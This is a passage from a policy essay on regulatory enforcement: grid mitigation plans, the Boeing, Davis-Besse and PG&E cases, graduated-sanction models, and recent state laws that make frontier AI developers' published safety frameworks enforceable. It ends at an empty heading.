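Rakoff's complaint about missing facts applies less to grid settlements. When Consolidated Edison agreed to pay $50,000 without admitting or denying a breach, NERC (2019) published the settlement under the company's name. Such notices usually describe the cause, the risk and the repairs. This is the regulator's account, and the company may not have accepted it. Engineers at other utilities can still learn from it without knowing whether a court would agree with every detail.

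### Naming the offenders

For years, NERC published notices about cybersecurity breaches but withheld the companies' names. It called the utility in the $2.7 million case an "Unidentified Registered Entity," and in another notice NERC (2019) replaced the company's registration number with a row of Xs. NERC and the utilities feared that an attacker could use a company's name and the description of its weak defenses to choose a target.

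Michael Mabee, a grid-security campaigner, filed freedom-of-information requests for the names and petitioned FERC to change the practice. Later in 2018, FERC identified the company in the $2.7 million case as Pacific Gas and Electric, California's largest utility. Critics argued that secrecy protected companies from embarrassment more than it protected the grid, since companies had repaired many of the weaknesses by the time NERC filed a notice. Without a name, customers and state regulators could not ask a utility whether it had fixed the problem or who was paying for it.

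In August 2019 the staffs of FERC and NERC proposed a compromise in which NERC would publish the company's name, the standards it had violated and the penalty, but keep the details confidential. This would have answered much of the security objection, because an attacker would learn little about the weakness. Utilities replied that even a name and a list of standards could help attackers find a company with poor defenses.

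The staffs abandoned the proposal in September 2020 and reduced disclosure instead. NERC now submits these notices to FERC confidentially and no longer publishes even the versions without names. The public still gets totals but cannot follow an individual case.

Companies that break other grid standards can still expect publicity. The text NERC proposed in its *Section 400 — Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement* provides for postings that name the company and describe the circumstances of the breach and the planned repairs, except for confidential information. The company can attach a signed statement giving its own version. FERC approved only part of the wider revision in 2022.

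Confidential notices also weaken deterrence. Shimshack and Ward's study of paper mills suggests that a fine can deter other companies only if they hear about it. Publishing the size of the fine and the type of breach without naming the company would restore part of the deterrent effect, with less risk to security than the detailed notices NERC used to publish.

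## Remediation plans and how they are verified

Most settlements require the company to fix the problem, and someone then has to check that it did. This can be harder than establishing the breach. An inspector can look up the date of a missed test, but has to wait to see whether the company keeps a promise to stop missing them. Grid regulators ask companies for plans that staff can check step by step. The FAA and the NRC rely more on inspectors at the site, and prosecutors sometimes insist on an outside monitor.

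### What a grid mitigation plan contains

NERC uses an example to show what it wants in a remediation plan. A tree grew too close to a 230-kilovolt line and caused a fault, and the line tripped and was back in service within five seconds. In the weak version of the plan, the company trims the tree, talks to the supervisor and the tree contractor, and gives its employees refresher training.

In the acceptable version, the company also finds out why nobody had noticed the tree. The contractor had flown over the line that spring, but undergrowth made the distance hard to judge from the air, and the inspection log had no way to mark a section as inspected but not complete. The company therefore removes the tree, checks the contractor's other work, patrols the rest of the line on foot and requires ground inspections of all its lines.

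NERC defines the root cause as the most basic reason for a problem, the one whose removal would have prevented it. If a contractor misuses a key, taking the key away deals only with the symptom. By continuing to ask why, the company may learn that the site controls its keys poorly because it still uses an antiquated system from before a merger. NERC warns that human error and lack of training are rarely the root cause, since most such mistakes trace back to management or procedures. Retraining one employee, the cheapest plan, is therefore rarely enough. ReliabilityFirst's *Mitigation Plans* adds that the root cause should be evident in the solution.

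The company also has to establish how far the problem extends. It can search by computer, by hand or by sampling, and it can stop early if it has a good reason. For example, if only one substation uses a faulty brand of relay, the company may not need to check the others. NERC wants companies to finish this search before they decide on a cause, because the additional cases may have different causes. Companies must report any further breaches they find while carrying out the plan, but NERC promises not to add penalties for them. Without that promise, a thorough search could increase the company's fine.

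Repairs can take years, so a formal plan must include steps to reduce the risk in the meantime. A utility that cannot test a relay until its next planned outage might confirm that the backup relay works.

Each step in the plan is a milestone with a planned completion date. Some milestones restore compliance, such as testing an overdue relay. Others add controls that prevent a repeat, detect it early or correct it, such as a monthly search for overdue tests. A company that needs more time must request an extension at least five business days before the completion date and give a reason. The regional entity can refuse the request.

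When the company finishes the work, it certifies completion and submits evidence, such as test records, revised procedures and training attendance lists. The regional entity checks the evidence against each milestone, and can ask for more or visit the site. If the company misses its deadline without an extension, the regional entity can demand a new plan and penalize the continuing breach.

### Lighter treatment for small breaches

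All remediation on the grid starts as less formal "mitigating activities." The regional entity asks for a formal plan if it thinks the case needs one.

| | Mitigating activities | Formal mitigation plan |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Within one year of the case going to FERC | A separate deadline for each milestone |
| Evidence of completion | Not always required | Required for each milestone |
| Reducing risk in the meantime | Expected, in no set form | Required, with the plan's expected effect on the grid |
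| Approval | Regional entity | Regional entity and NERC, which then submits the plan to FERC |

Landry notes that regulators might not require evidence that a company has completed mitigating activities. The company must still keep its proof in case it is asked for later, as NERC and FERC staff do in their joint reviews of the two lighter tracks. The earlier review covered 32 of 173 Find, Fix, Track and Report cases. If staff chose those cases at random, a company that falsely claimed to have finished had about a one in five chance of facing questions. That may be enough to deter a company from lying about a late battery test, since it saves little by doing so.

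NERC reports that about 80% of the mitigation companies completed over the past five years was done within six months of reporting the breach. This figure leaves out unfinished work, and for small breaches the completion date may be the company's own claim. Repeat breaches are a better test of whether repairs work. NERC says that fewer than 16% of moderate and serious breaches over the same period had an earlier, similar breach that led to a heavier penalty or track. But staff count a breach as a repeat only if they recognize it as similar to an earlier one, and the figure excludes minimal-risk breaches, which are the great majority.

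### FirstEnergy's relay plan from breach to verification

FirstEnergy's 154 overdue relays show how long a formal plan can take. The dates come from the notice that NERC filed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 14, 2012 | The breach begins when the standard becomes binding on the company |
| April 7, 2016 | FirstEnergy finishes the last overdue test |
| August 8, 2016 | FirstEnergy finishes correcting its database and reports the breach |
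| October 10, 2016 | A new process for recording equipment takes effect |
| December 29, 2017 | FirstEnergy completes the mitigation plan |
| January 26, 2018 | ReliabilityFirst verifies completion |
| March 31, 2019 | Target date for a wider review of substations |

Testing was a small part of the work. FirstEnergy first identified only the 46 relays on the wrong schedule. It then compared station diagrams with the records and found 108 relays missing from its maintenance database, which more than tripled the known size of the breach. Errors were hard to spot because each operating company had entered its own data.

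To prevent a repeat, FirstEnergy gave the job of entering data to one department. Project managers now have to confirm that new equipment is in the database before anyone switches it on. Each month the company also compares the database with its financial records of equipment in service. This is a good check because the financial records are kept for another purpose, so a relay that the maintenance staff forget should still appear in them.

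ReliabilityFirst verified the plan four weeks after FirstEnergy completed it, but the same notice also describes a review of about 710 additional substations, with a target date 14 months later. ReliabilityFirst may have regarded this review as extra work, or the description may have been out of date by the time of filing. If the review was still under way, ReliabilityFirst had verified the plan before FirstEnergy knew the full extent of the problem.

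The review also left out FirstEnergy's southern area, which the company considered low risk because staff had completed an inventory there in 2010 under an earlier mitigation plan. That was a reasonable way to save effort, but the inventory could not reveal unrecorded equipment installed later.

### Inspectors, self-audits and monitors

The people who check repairs differ in how much they can see for themselves.

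| Arrangement | Who checks | What they may see | If the company misses a milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid mitigation plan | Regional entity | The evidence the company submits, and more on request or at an audit | An extension, a new plan or a penalty |
| FAA comprehensive fix | The company, through a self-audit, and then an FAA inspector | The company's records, facilities and staff | The FAA can withdraw its acceptance of the report and open an enforcement case |
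| NRC corrective action program | Resident inspectors and visiting teams | Nearly everything at the plant, including the full log of problems | The finding stays open, and more inspections, a notice or a fine may follow |
| Independent monitor | An outside lawyer or firm that the company pays | Documents and employees, but usually not confidential legal advice | Prosecutors can extend the agreement or declare a breach |

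The FAA's self-audit tests whether the fix worked, which a list of completed milestones does not do. An airline that retrained its mechanics after faulty repairs would check a sample of later repairs as well as the training attendance list. The airline does this audit itself, so the inspector still has to judge whether the sample was fair. The airline also has a strong reason not to abandon the fix, because the FAA can then pursue the violation it had agreed to drop.

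A nuclear plant's corrective action program takes in thousands of entries a year. Resident inspectors routinely read new entries and follow up on some, and a visiting team examines the whole program every two years. If a finding is white or worse, the NRC sends inspectors to review the company's account of the problem's cause and extent. In the more serious cases, the inspectors assess the extent themselves. This is expensive and requires inspectors who already know the plant. A regional entity that oversees hundreds of utilities could not do the same for every late test.

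Prosecutors use monitors when they doubt that a company will report honestly on itself. Typically the company nominates several candidates, and the Justice Department chooses one. The monitor interviews employees, tests the new procedures and reports to both the company and the prosecutors, often for two or three years. The NRC can do something similar by writing an outside review into a confirmatory order. A monitor has no power to punish, so monitoring works only if prosecutors are willing to act on a bad report.

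### Boeing's 2015 settlement with the FAA

Boeing has twice faced findings that it broke a settlement about its own compliance. In December 2015 it settled several pending and potential FAA enforcement cases. In one, the FAA alleged that Boeing had missed a deadline for giving airlines instructions for reducing the risk of fuel tank explosions. Boeing paid $12 million and promised to improve, over the next five years, how it tracked and met its regulatory duties. The FAA could collect up to $24 million more if Boeing broke the terms.

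In February 2021 the FAA collected $5.4 million of that reserve, saying that Boeing had missed some of its improvement targets and that some managers had not made compliance enough of a priority. Boeing said it was strengthening its processes. Boeing also paid about $1.2 million to settle newer cases, in which the FAA had alleged, among other things, that managers pressured employees who did safety work on the agency's behalf. The FAA made a similar allegation in 2025, when it proposed the $3.1 million penalty.

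The settlement let the FAA penalize Boeing for missing targets without proving a new violation of the aviation rules. However, the FAA collected less than a quarter of the reserve, and only after the five years were over, too late to push Boeing to meet the targets.

### The criminal case against Boeing

The Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the FAA, alleging that it had misled the agency about a flight-control system on the 737 MAX. The system was linked to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines, and to strengthen its program for preventing fraud.

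Prosecutors did not require a monitor, and Boeing instead reported on its own progress to the Justice Department. Prosecutors blamed the deception on two of Boeing's technical pilots and said that misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it.

Boeing's agreement with the Justice Department was due to expire on January 7, 2024. Two days earlier, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), Paul Cassell, a lawyer for families of the crash victims, writes that the accident exposed Boeing's failure to meet its safety obligations under the agreement. In May 2024, the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design and enforce an adequate program against fraud. The timing suggests that without the accident, the agreement might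 have expired with Boeing's own reports as the main evidence of compliance.

Boeing maintained that it had honored the agreement. It had an arguable case, because the agreement was mainly about preventing fraud, and assembling an aircraft badly is not in itself fraud. No court decided whether Boeing had breached the agreement. In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay another fine and accept an independent monitor for three years.

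Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that deal in December 2024. He objected to the court's small role in selecting and supervising the monitor, and to a provision on considering diversity in that selection. While the two sides renegotiated, the administration changed, and the Justice Department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. In the new deal, reached in May 2025, Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million fine, provide $444.5 million for the families, and spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). A compliance consultant replaced the monitor.

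Prosecutors asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge, arguing that a jury might acquit Boeing. A jury had already acquitted a former Boeing technical pilot in 2022, the only individual prosecutors had charged. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, although he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public." He also criticized leaving Boeing to reform itself with the help of a consultant it chose. But he concluded that the law did not let him refuse the dismissal merely because he disagreed with prosecutors about the public interest.

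Some of the families appealed, arguing that prosecutors had not properly consulted them. Boeing's lawyer, Paul Clement, told the appeals court that more than 60 other families "affirmatively supported" the deal and that dozens more did not oppose it, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). He said Boeing deeply regretted the crashes, had taken extraordinary steps to improve its internal processes and had paid the families substantial compensation.

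A three-judge panel ruled against the families on March 31, 2026. Boeing and the government then opposed a rehearing by the full court (Chiem, *Boeing, DOJ Say No Need For Full 5th Circ. Review Of NPA*, 2026). In May the court refused to rehear the case and said it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). The Supreme Court was then the families' only remaining option. The rulings concerned victims' rights and the limits of judicial power, so they did not settle whether the 2025 deal was a good one.

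The finding of breach cost Boeing about $1.1 billion in new payments and investments. But it did not lead to a conviction or a monitor, and money could not replace either of them.

### Why companies leave promised work undone

Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning about breaches also applies to promises of repair. Let K be what a company saves by leaving the promised work undone. Let v be the chance that a verifier notices, u the chance that the regulator then acts, and D the penalty it has in reserve. A company that cares only about its expected costs will finish the work when

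K ≤ v × u × D

Suppose the reserve is $24 million, as in Boeing's 2015 settlement, and both chances are 50%. The expected penalty is then $6 million, so a company would come out ahead financially by neglecting the work if that saved it more than $6 million.

Checking only paperwork lowers v. If a milestone is "train all technicians," an attendance list proves that the company met it, even if the technicians learned nothing. A regulator can ask for evidence of results instead. FirstEnergy's monthly comparison produces such evidence, because it reveals missing equipment whether or not staff followed the new procedure. Tests of results take longer, though, and a regulator that waits for them has to keep the case open.

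If a company defines the root cause too narrowly, even honest and complete verification will only confirm that it carried out steps that don't fix the problem. Boeing's 2021 agreement may be an example. Prosecutors had traced the fraud to two pilots, so they asked for a better anti-fraud program. If the problem was how Boeing weighed safety against its schedules, such a program could have addressed only part of it. Companies have an incentive to prefer a narrow cause because it costs less to fix. For this reason, the NRC's practice of sending its own inspectors to examine the cause in serious cases is worth more than reviewing the paperwork again.

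A verifier who depends on the company for future work also has a reason to be lenient. The regulator can reduce this problem by choosing from the company's candidates, and reduce it further by choosing freely, though the company may know better who understands its technology. In either case, the company can reasonably pay for the work, as long as it can't dismiss the verifier or edit the report. Any law that requires audits of AI developers also has to settle who chooses the auditor.

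A grid company usually agrees to a fixed fine in its settlement, and any long repair projects continue afterward. If the company then misses a deadline, the regional entity can penalize it only by starting a new dispute. In the FAA's 2015 settlement, Boeing agreed in advance to an additional penalty that it would owe only if it failed to meet its commitments. A regulator could improve on this by canceling the deferred penalty in stages as it verified each milestone, so that the company still risked a penalty throughout the plan.

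A large penalty held in reserve has little effect if the regulator is reluctant to impose it. When a regulator declares a breach, it admits that its settlement failed, and it may have to prove an old case with witnesses who have since left. The Justice Department had a criminal charge pending against Boeing, a far heavier threat than the FAA's $24 million, and still settled twice more after it found a breach. Smaller penalties that fall due automatically can be more credible, but they only work if the milestones are precise enough that both sides can tell when the company has missed one.

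## Escalation for repeated, severe and intentional breaches

A company that fails to make promised repairs or knowingly breaks a rule can face stronger measures than a fine. The NRC's main one is the order, which can suspend a license or require a company to stop a particular activity. Under the draft policy that Wright approved, the agency can issue an order for any violation at Levels I to III, with a fine or instead of one. The company normally gets the chance of a hearing first, but the order can take effect immediately if public health, safety or security requires it, or if the violation was willful.

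Regulators can also limit how much a company produces. In January 2024 the FAA capped Boeing's output of 737 MAX aircraft and did not raise the limit until October 2025. A cap costs the company sales every month, which gives managers a reason to finish repairs.

The NRC can also act against individuals by barring them from all licensed work, including contractors and employees who hold no license. Barring one engineer is easier than closing a plant because it does not interrupt the electricity supply. However, the threat of a ban may silence witnesses who took part in the misconduct. In July 2026 the NRC added guidance on how to treat people who raise allegations but have engaged in deliberate misconduct themselves.

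Regulators refer evidence of crimes, such as false statements to the regulator, to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. A company that promptly corrects a mistake in a submission before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies on it generally faces no action. If a company leaves a serious falsehood uncorrected, the NRC may decide that it cannot trust the company and suspend or revoke its license.

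### What a second breach costs

All four regimes can withhold lenient treatment from repeat offenders. Under the NRC's formula, if an inspector finds an unintentional Level III violation at a reactor with a clean record, the operator pays nothing as long as it repairs the violation well. If an inspector finds another such violation within two years, the operator normally pays $185,000, even if the second repair is just as good.

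### Why past offenders get more inspections

Winston Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*, showed how treating past offenders more harshly can get companies to comply even when fines are low. He was trying to explain why companies comply with American environmental law much of the time. According to *Regulatory Dealing*, they do so even though the EPA rarely pursues the violations it observes and the expected penalties are small compared with the cost of compliance.

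In Harrington's model, the regulator divides companies into two groups and moves them between groups based on what inspectors find. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Ordinary group | Target group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection each year | 10% | 40% |
| If an inspector finds a breach | A warning and a move to the target group | A $20,000 fine, and the company stays |
| If an inspector confirms compliance | The company stays | A return to the ordinary group |

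Suppose compliance costs $10,000 a year. The expected fine in the target group is 40% of $20,000, or $8,000, so a company that looked only one year ahead would break the rule in either group.

Over many years, however, complying while in the target group is much cheaper than never complying. A company that never complies ends up in the group permanently and pays an average of $8,000 a year. A company that complies while in the group gets out after an average of 2.5 years, and can then break the rule for an average of ten years before an inspector catches it. Over those 12.5 years it spends $25,000 on compliance, or $2,000 a year.

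This company complies a fifth of the time and never pays a fine. The regulator inspects it in 16% of years on average. If the regulator instead inspected every company at that rate and charged a $20,000 fine for every breach it found, the expected fine would be $3,200 and no company would comply.

The regulator can increase compliance by making it harder to leave the target group. If it releases a company after only one in four clean inspections, the company spends half its time in the group and pays $5,000 a year on average, less than the $8,000 it would pay if it never complied. The scheme fails beyond 80% compliance, because never complying becomes cheaper.

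The threat works only on companies that care about the future. In the original example, a company stays in the target group and pays the fines if a dollar next year is worth less than 40 cents to it now. In Scholz's *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, cooperation likewise depends on companies caring enough about later encounters to give up a short-term gain.

Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested Harrington's model in a laboratory, with participants who moved between two such groups. Compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, and a simple model of imperfect reasoning explained the difference. Regulators should therefore not expect companies to respond precisely to small changes in inspection rates.

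*Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) describes a scheme that also uses a target group, but moves companies into it at random and releases them only when an inspection shows compliance. This requires fewer inspections than Harrington's scheme, but random selection may be hard to justify to a company that has done nothing wrong. *Regulatory Dealing* suggests that the EPA tolerates some breaches in exchange for better compliance elsewhere, so low fines could also reflect a bargain.

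The company in Harrington's model breaks the rule most of the time while in the ordinary group. That may be acceptable for small pollution discharges, but not for a reactor. The model also assumes that inspectors recognize any breach they see.

### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

A subsidiary of FirstEnergy, the utility with the overdue relays, used to run the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The reactor's cooling water contains boric acid, which can corrode steel if it leaks through cracks in the nozzles on the reactor's lid. In August 2001, after other plants had found such cracks, the NRC asked operators to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. An inspection required a shutdown, and the company wanted to wait until the refueling it had planned for late March.

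Its staff sent the NRC five letters arguing that the plant was safe. The Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2006) describes several false statements in the letters. One letter claimed that staff had inspected the entire lid in 1996, although an engineer who approved the letter had made a video showing that a full inspection was impossible. Another claimed that staff had cleaned the lid in 2000 to prepare it for a later inspection, although the engineer responsible knew that large deposits remained.

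The NRC had already drafted an order to shut the plant. According to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, the NRC told the company of this in late November and asked whether it could offer anything to prevent the order. The company proposed to shut down by February 16, lower the reactor's temperature slightly and take other precautions. The NRC accepted, though one of its officials called the measures "window dressing."

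On March 7, 2002, the company found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid. Acid had eaten through the six-inch steel and left only a thin, bulging lining. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

At the lower enforcement steps, the NRC had missed years of warnings. The plant's unexplained leakage had risen from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25, still below the NRC's limit of 1. Staff had to clean acid from the air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Inspectors saw many of these signs but did not know what they meant and assumed the company would deal with them. In 1999 the NRC had cited the company for weaknesses in its program for controlling this kind of corrosion, but it never checked all the improvements the company had promised.

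The NRC also rated every finding at the plant green from April 2000 until the discovery and regarded the company as a good performer, so it inspected the plant less. A regulator following Harrington's model would do the same. Regulators that rely on a company's record also need to carry out some inspections regardless of that record.

The NRC kept the plant shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $640 million in lost time, repairs and preparations to restart. In April 2005 the agency proposed a fine of $5.45 million, which NRC (2006) called the largest in its history. According to NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (2005), the agency could have charged about $75 million for operating with a leak throughout the fuel cycle but chose $5 million, partly because the shutdown had already been so expensive. Four willful violations, including the false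 statements, added only $450,000. The company had earned no credits, and the formula would have doubled the base amounts, but the statutory limit prevented this.

In January 2006 the subsidiary agreed to pay another $28 million to defer prosecution. The Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006) says the amount reflected the revenue the company had gained by misleading the NRC. The company could not deduct the payment from its taxes or recover it from customers. The Vindicator's *Nuke plant owners agree to $28M fine* puts FirstEnergy's annual income at $878 million, so the payment equaled about 12 days of income.

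Individuals also faced sanctions. The NRC (2005) banned one engineer from licensed work for five years. A court sentenced another former employee to four months of home confinement and three years of probation, according to the Justice Department's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008).

The shutdown cost about 19 times as much as the two corporate penalties combined. A loss that large should worry an operator who expects to be caught, but it also makes hiding a problem more tempting. The criminal case also did not rule out lenient treatment later. In 2021 prosecutors charged the parent company over a corruption scheme to win subsidies for Davis-Besse and another plant, and again deferred prosecution, in exchange for a $230 million fine, according to Nuclear News' *FirstEnergy charged with fraud, agrees to $230 million fine* (2021) and Power Magazine.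 Because the misconduct was different, the second case is little evidence of whether the earlier penalties had improved safety.

### PG&E after San Bruno

On September 9, 2010, a gas pipeline ruptured beneath a neighborhood in San Bruno, near San Francisco. The explosion and fire killed eight people, injured 66 and destroyed dozens of houses, according to Courthouse News. The pipeline belonged to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the utility that later paid $2.7 million over its exposed data.

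Federal investigators traced the rupture to a badly welded section of pipe that PG&E had installed in 1956. The company's records wrongly listed it as seamless, so its program for finding dangerous pipes did not look for a bad seam. Regulations exempted older pipelines from a pressure test that might have exposed the weld, and state auditors had not noticed the weaknesses in PG&E's program.

The state had also been slow to respond to an earlier accident. In December 2008 a leak from a PG&E gas line caused a fatal explosion near Sacramento. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) fined the company $38 million, but only in late 2011, more than a year after the San Bruno explosion and too late to prevent it.

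In April 2015 the CPUC ordered PG&E's shareholders to pay $1.6 billion for nearly 2,500 violations. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *CPUC Penalizes PG&E $1.6 Billion for Pipeline Violations* breaks this down into $850 million for safety improvements, $400 million in credits to customers, a $300 million fine and about $50 million for other remedies. PG&E said that it did not expect to appeal and that it had already spent billions of shareholders' dollars on gas safety, according to ABC30's *California regulators vote to penalize PG&E $1.6 billion*.

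PG&E's shares had risen 3% after the CPUC's president, Michael Picker, proposed the penalty a month earlier. KQED's *CPUC Approves $1.6 Billion Fine for PG&E Over San Bruno Disaster* reports that Picker pointed to this rise and doubted that shareholders were uncomfortable. But he also said he had meant to keep penalties within $2.45 billion to avoid raising PG&E's borrowing costs. The rise in the share price does not show that the penalty was painless, since investors may have expected a larger one.

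The criminal penalty was much smaller. In August 2016 a federal jury convicted PG&E of five pipeline safety violations and of obstructing the accident investigation. Prosecutors had sought up to $562 million but dropped that demand during the trial, leaving a maximum fine of $3 million. In January 2017 the judge imposed that fine, five years of probation and an outside monitor.

Probation did not prevent another disaster. In November 2018 one of PG&E's power lines started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people, and in 2020 the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. When probation ended in January 2022, the supervising judge, William Alsup, wrote that the attempt to rehabilitate PG&E had failed. The original case concerned gas pipelines, so the sanctions may have improved gas safety without making the electricity business any safer.

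### Does graduated enforcement work?

Two disasters cannot show how often escalation succeeds, because successful cases rarely make the news. Researchers have looked for broader evidence in surveys and in records of inspections and fines.

The most direct test of Ayres and Braithwaite's theory is *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement*, by Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker (2009). They used a survey of large Australian businesses about their dealings with the competition and consumer regulator to test two versions of the theory separately, one based on tit-for-tat and the other on dialogue and repairing harm. They found only limited support. The companies reported their own conduct, so some may have described themselves too favorably.

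The evidence for escalation is stronger in environmental enforcement. Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, studied the EPA's practice of imposing higher fines and closer scrutiny on repeat violators of air pollution rules. They estimated that without escalation, pollution damage would be 164% higher for the same total fines. This supports Harrington's idea, but the figure comes from a model of plants' investment decisions, not from an experiment comparing plants that faced escalation with plants that did not.

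Fines can also lead companies to do more than the law requires. In a study of paper mills, Shimshack and Ward found that one fine deterred violations across a state. They later found that fines led even mills within their legal limits to pollute less. In a 2011 review, Wayne Gray and Shimshack concluded that environmental inspections and enforcement reduce both violations and emissions, including at plants the regulator has not targeted.

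Some of the best evidence on accidents comes from workplace safety. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared California workplaces randomly chosen for state inspection with similar ones that were not. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces. Random selection makes it unlikely that the inspected employers were already more careful, but the study tested inspections, not escalating sanctions.

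A review of workplace studies by Emile Tompa and colleagues (2016) found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties do not. This casts doubt on a system that closes most cases with a warning. The finding would be less of a concern if warnings work only because firms expect to be fined for ignoring them, but the review does not establish whether that is so.

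None of this proves that escalation prevents rare disasters. Suppose escalation halves each reactor's annual chance of a serious accident from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. Among 100 reactors over 20 years, the expected number of accidents would fall from two to one, and nobody could distinguish that from luck. Regulators therefore have to rely on precursors such as leaks and failed tests, which are useful only if regulators recognize them.

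### When the company is too important to close

Regulators seldom use their strongest sanctions on companies the public depends on. Closing PG&E would have cut off gas and electricity to millions of people, and a large fine could have raised its borrowing costs. A company that knows this may not take the threat of such sanctions seriously.

One option is to change who runs the company while the service continues. When PG&E left bankruptcy in 2020, California adopted a six-step enforcement process for the company. The process starts with extra reporting and moves through closer state oversight, a monitor, a restructuring officer and a receiver, who would take control of the company. The last step is a review of its license. The CPUC put PG&E on the first step in April 2021 because of how it had prioritized tree trimming near power lines, and released it in December 2022. Nobody has tested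 the upper steps, but a threat to appoint a receiver is more believable than a threat to cut off power.

Davis-Besse also shows that a regulator can keep an expensive plant closed for two years once the danger is obvious. The NRC was far more reluctant to close it before the hole was found. Its inspector general concluded that a desire to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the delay. The NRC disputed this, and GAO could not settle the matter because the NRC had not documented its decision. Such decisions would be easier to review if staff had to record why they chose not to escalate.

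### Leniency, profit and capture

Another objection is that penalty discounts make breaches profitable. In *Profitable Misconduct*, Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) argue that reducing penalties for companies that report themselves or set up compliance programs can increase harm when deterrence is already weak. They also find that managers' pay contracts often undermine penalties on both the company and the managers themselves.

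Arlen and Kraakman favor a high penalty that falls if the company polices itself. FERC's guidelines come close to this because they never waive the whole penalty. The two positions are compatible, since discounting a penalty that is already too low weakens deterrence further. But a higher penalty may still fail to deter if the managers who took the risk keep their bonuses.

Leniency can also develop through private contacts. San Diego Reader reported that emails showed the CPUC's former head and two other senior officials trying to find a judge who would treat PG&E leniently. A strict penalty schedule would not have prevented this, because officials can influence who applies it. Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy of involving outsiders addresses the problem more directly, as does publishing such contacts.

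### When the first breach is the catastrophe

A company may cause a disaster before the regulator has penalized it for anything. Enforcement based on Harrington's model makes this more likely in one respect, because companies with clean records get the fewest inspections. Penalties afterward may also exceed what the company can pay. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 because of wildfire claims.

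Graduated enforcement allows a case to start above the lowest sanction. A serious grid breach goes straight to a full Notice of Penalty, and the NRC can immediately suspend a license for a first violation. These powers help only if the regulator uses them before harm occurs.

The NRC had the power to close Davis-Besse, but thought that closing it because of a leak required nearly certain proof of the leak, which it could not get without closing the plant. If an early shutdown would cost $50 million and prevent an accident that would cost $50 billion, it would be worthwhile if the chance of the accident were above one in 1,000. That is far less certainty than the NRC thought it needed.

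GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance for shutdown decisions. The NRC disagreed, and also objected that GAO's report gave an unbalanced account of the agency's actions (NRC, 2004). Such guidance could have set out what staff should do when the evidence was incomplete and the company's own assurances were the main reason to delay a shutdown, though it would not have exposed the false statements in FirstEnergy's letters.

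## Which laws make published AI safety commitments enforceable

California, New York and Illinois require large frontier AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the states' attorneys general can sue violators for fines. No state law on frontier AI lets an agency shut a developer down the way the NRC shut down the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. The European Union reaches a similar result less directly, but its maximum fines are far higher and it can order a model off the market.

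### From the Seoul commitments to state law

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and to name the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. A company that broke these promises faced criticism but no penalty.

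California was the first state to make published AI safety commitments enforceable. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader safety bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. The group reported in June 2025, and in September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which built on its recommendations, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier with First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lawmakers found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. They therefore required large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, and the duty to comply makes a company's own promises legally binding.

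New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December and signed an agreed amendment in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the act close to California's law. It also cut the maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The limit for a first violation fell to $1 million, where the original act had set $10 million, and the limit for later violations fell to $3 million, down from $30 million.

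Illinois followed with SB 315, which the state House passed 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026) and Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as using the same core template. OpenAI has endorsed that template as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism" (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*).

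### What a developer has to promise

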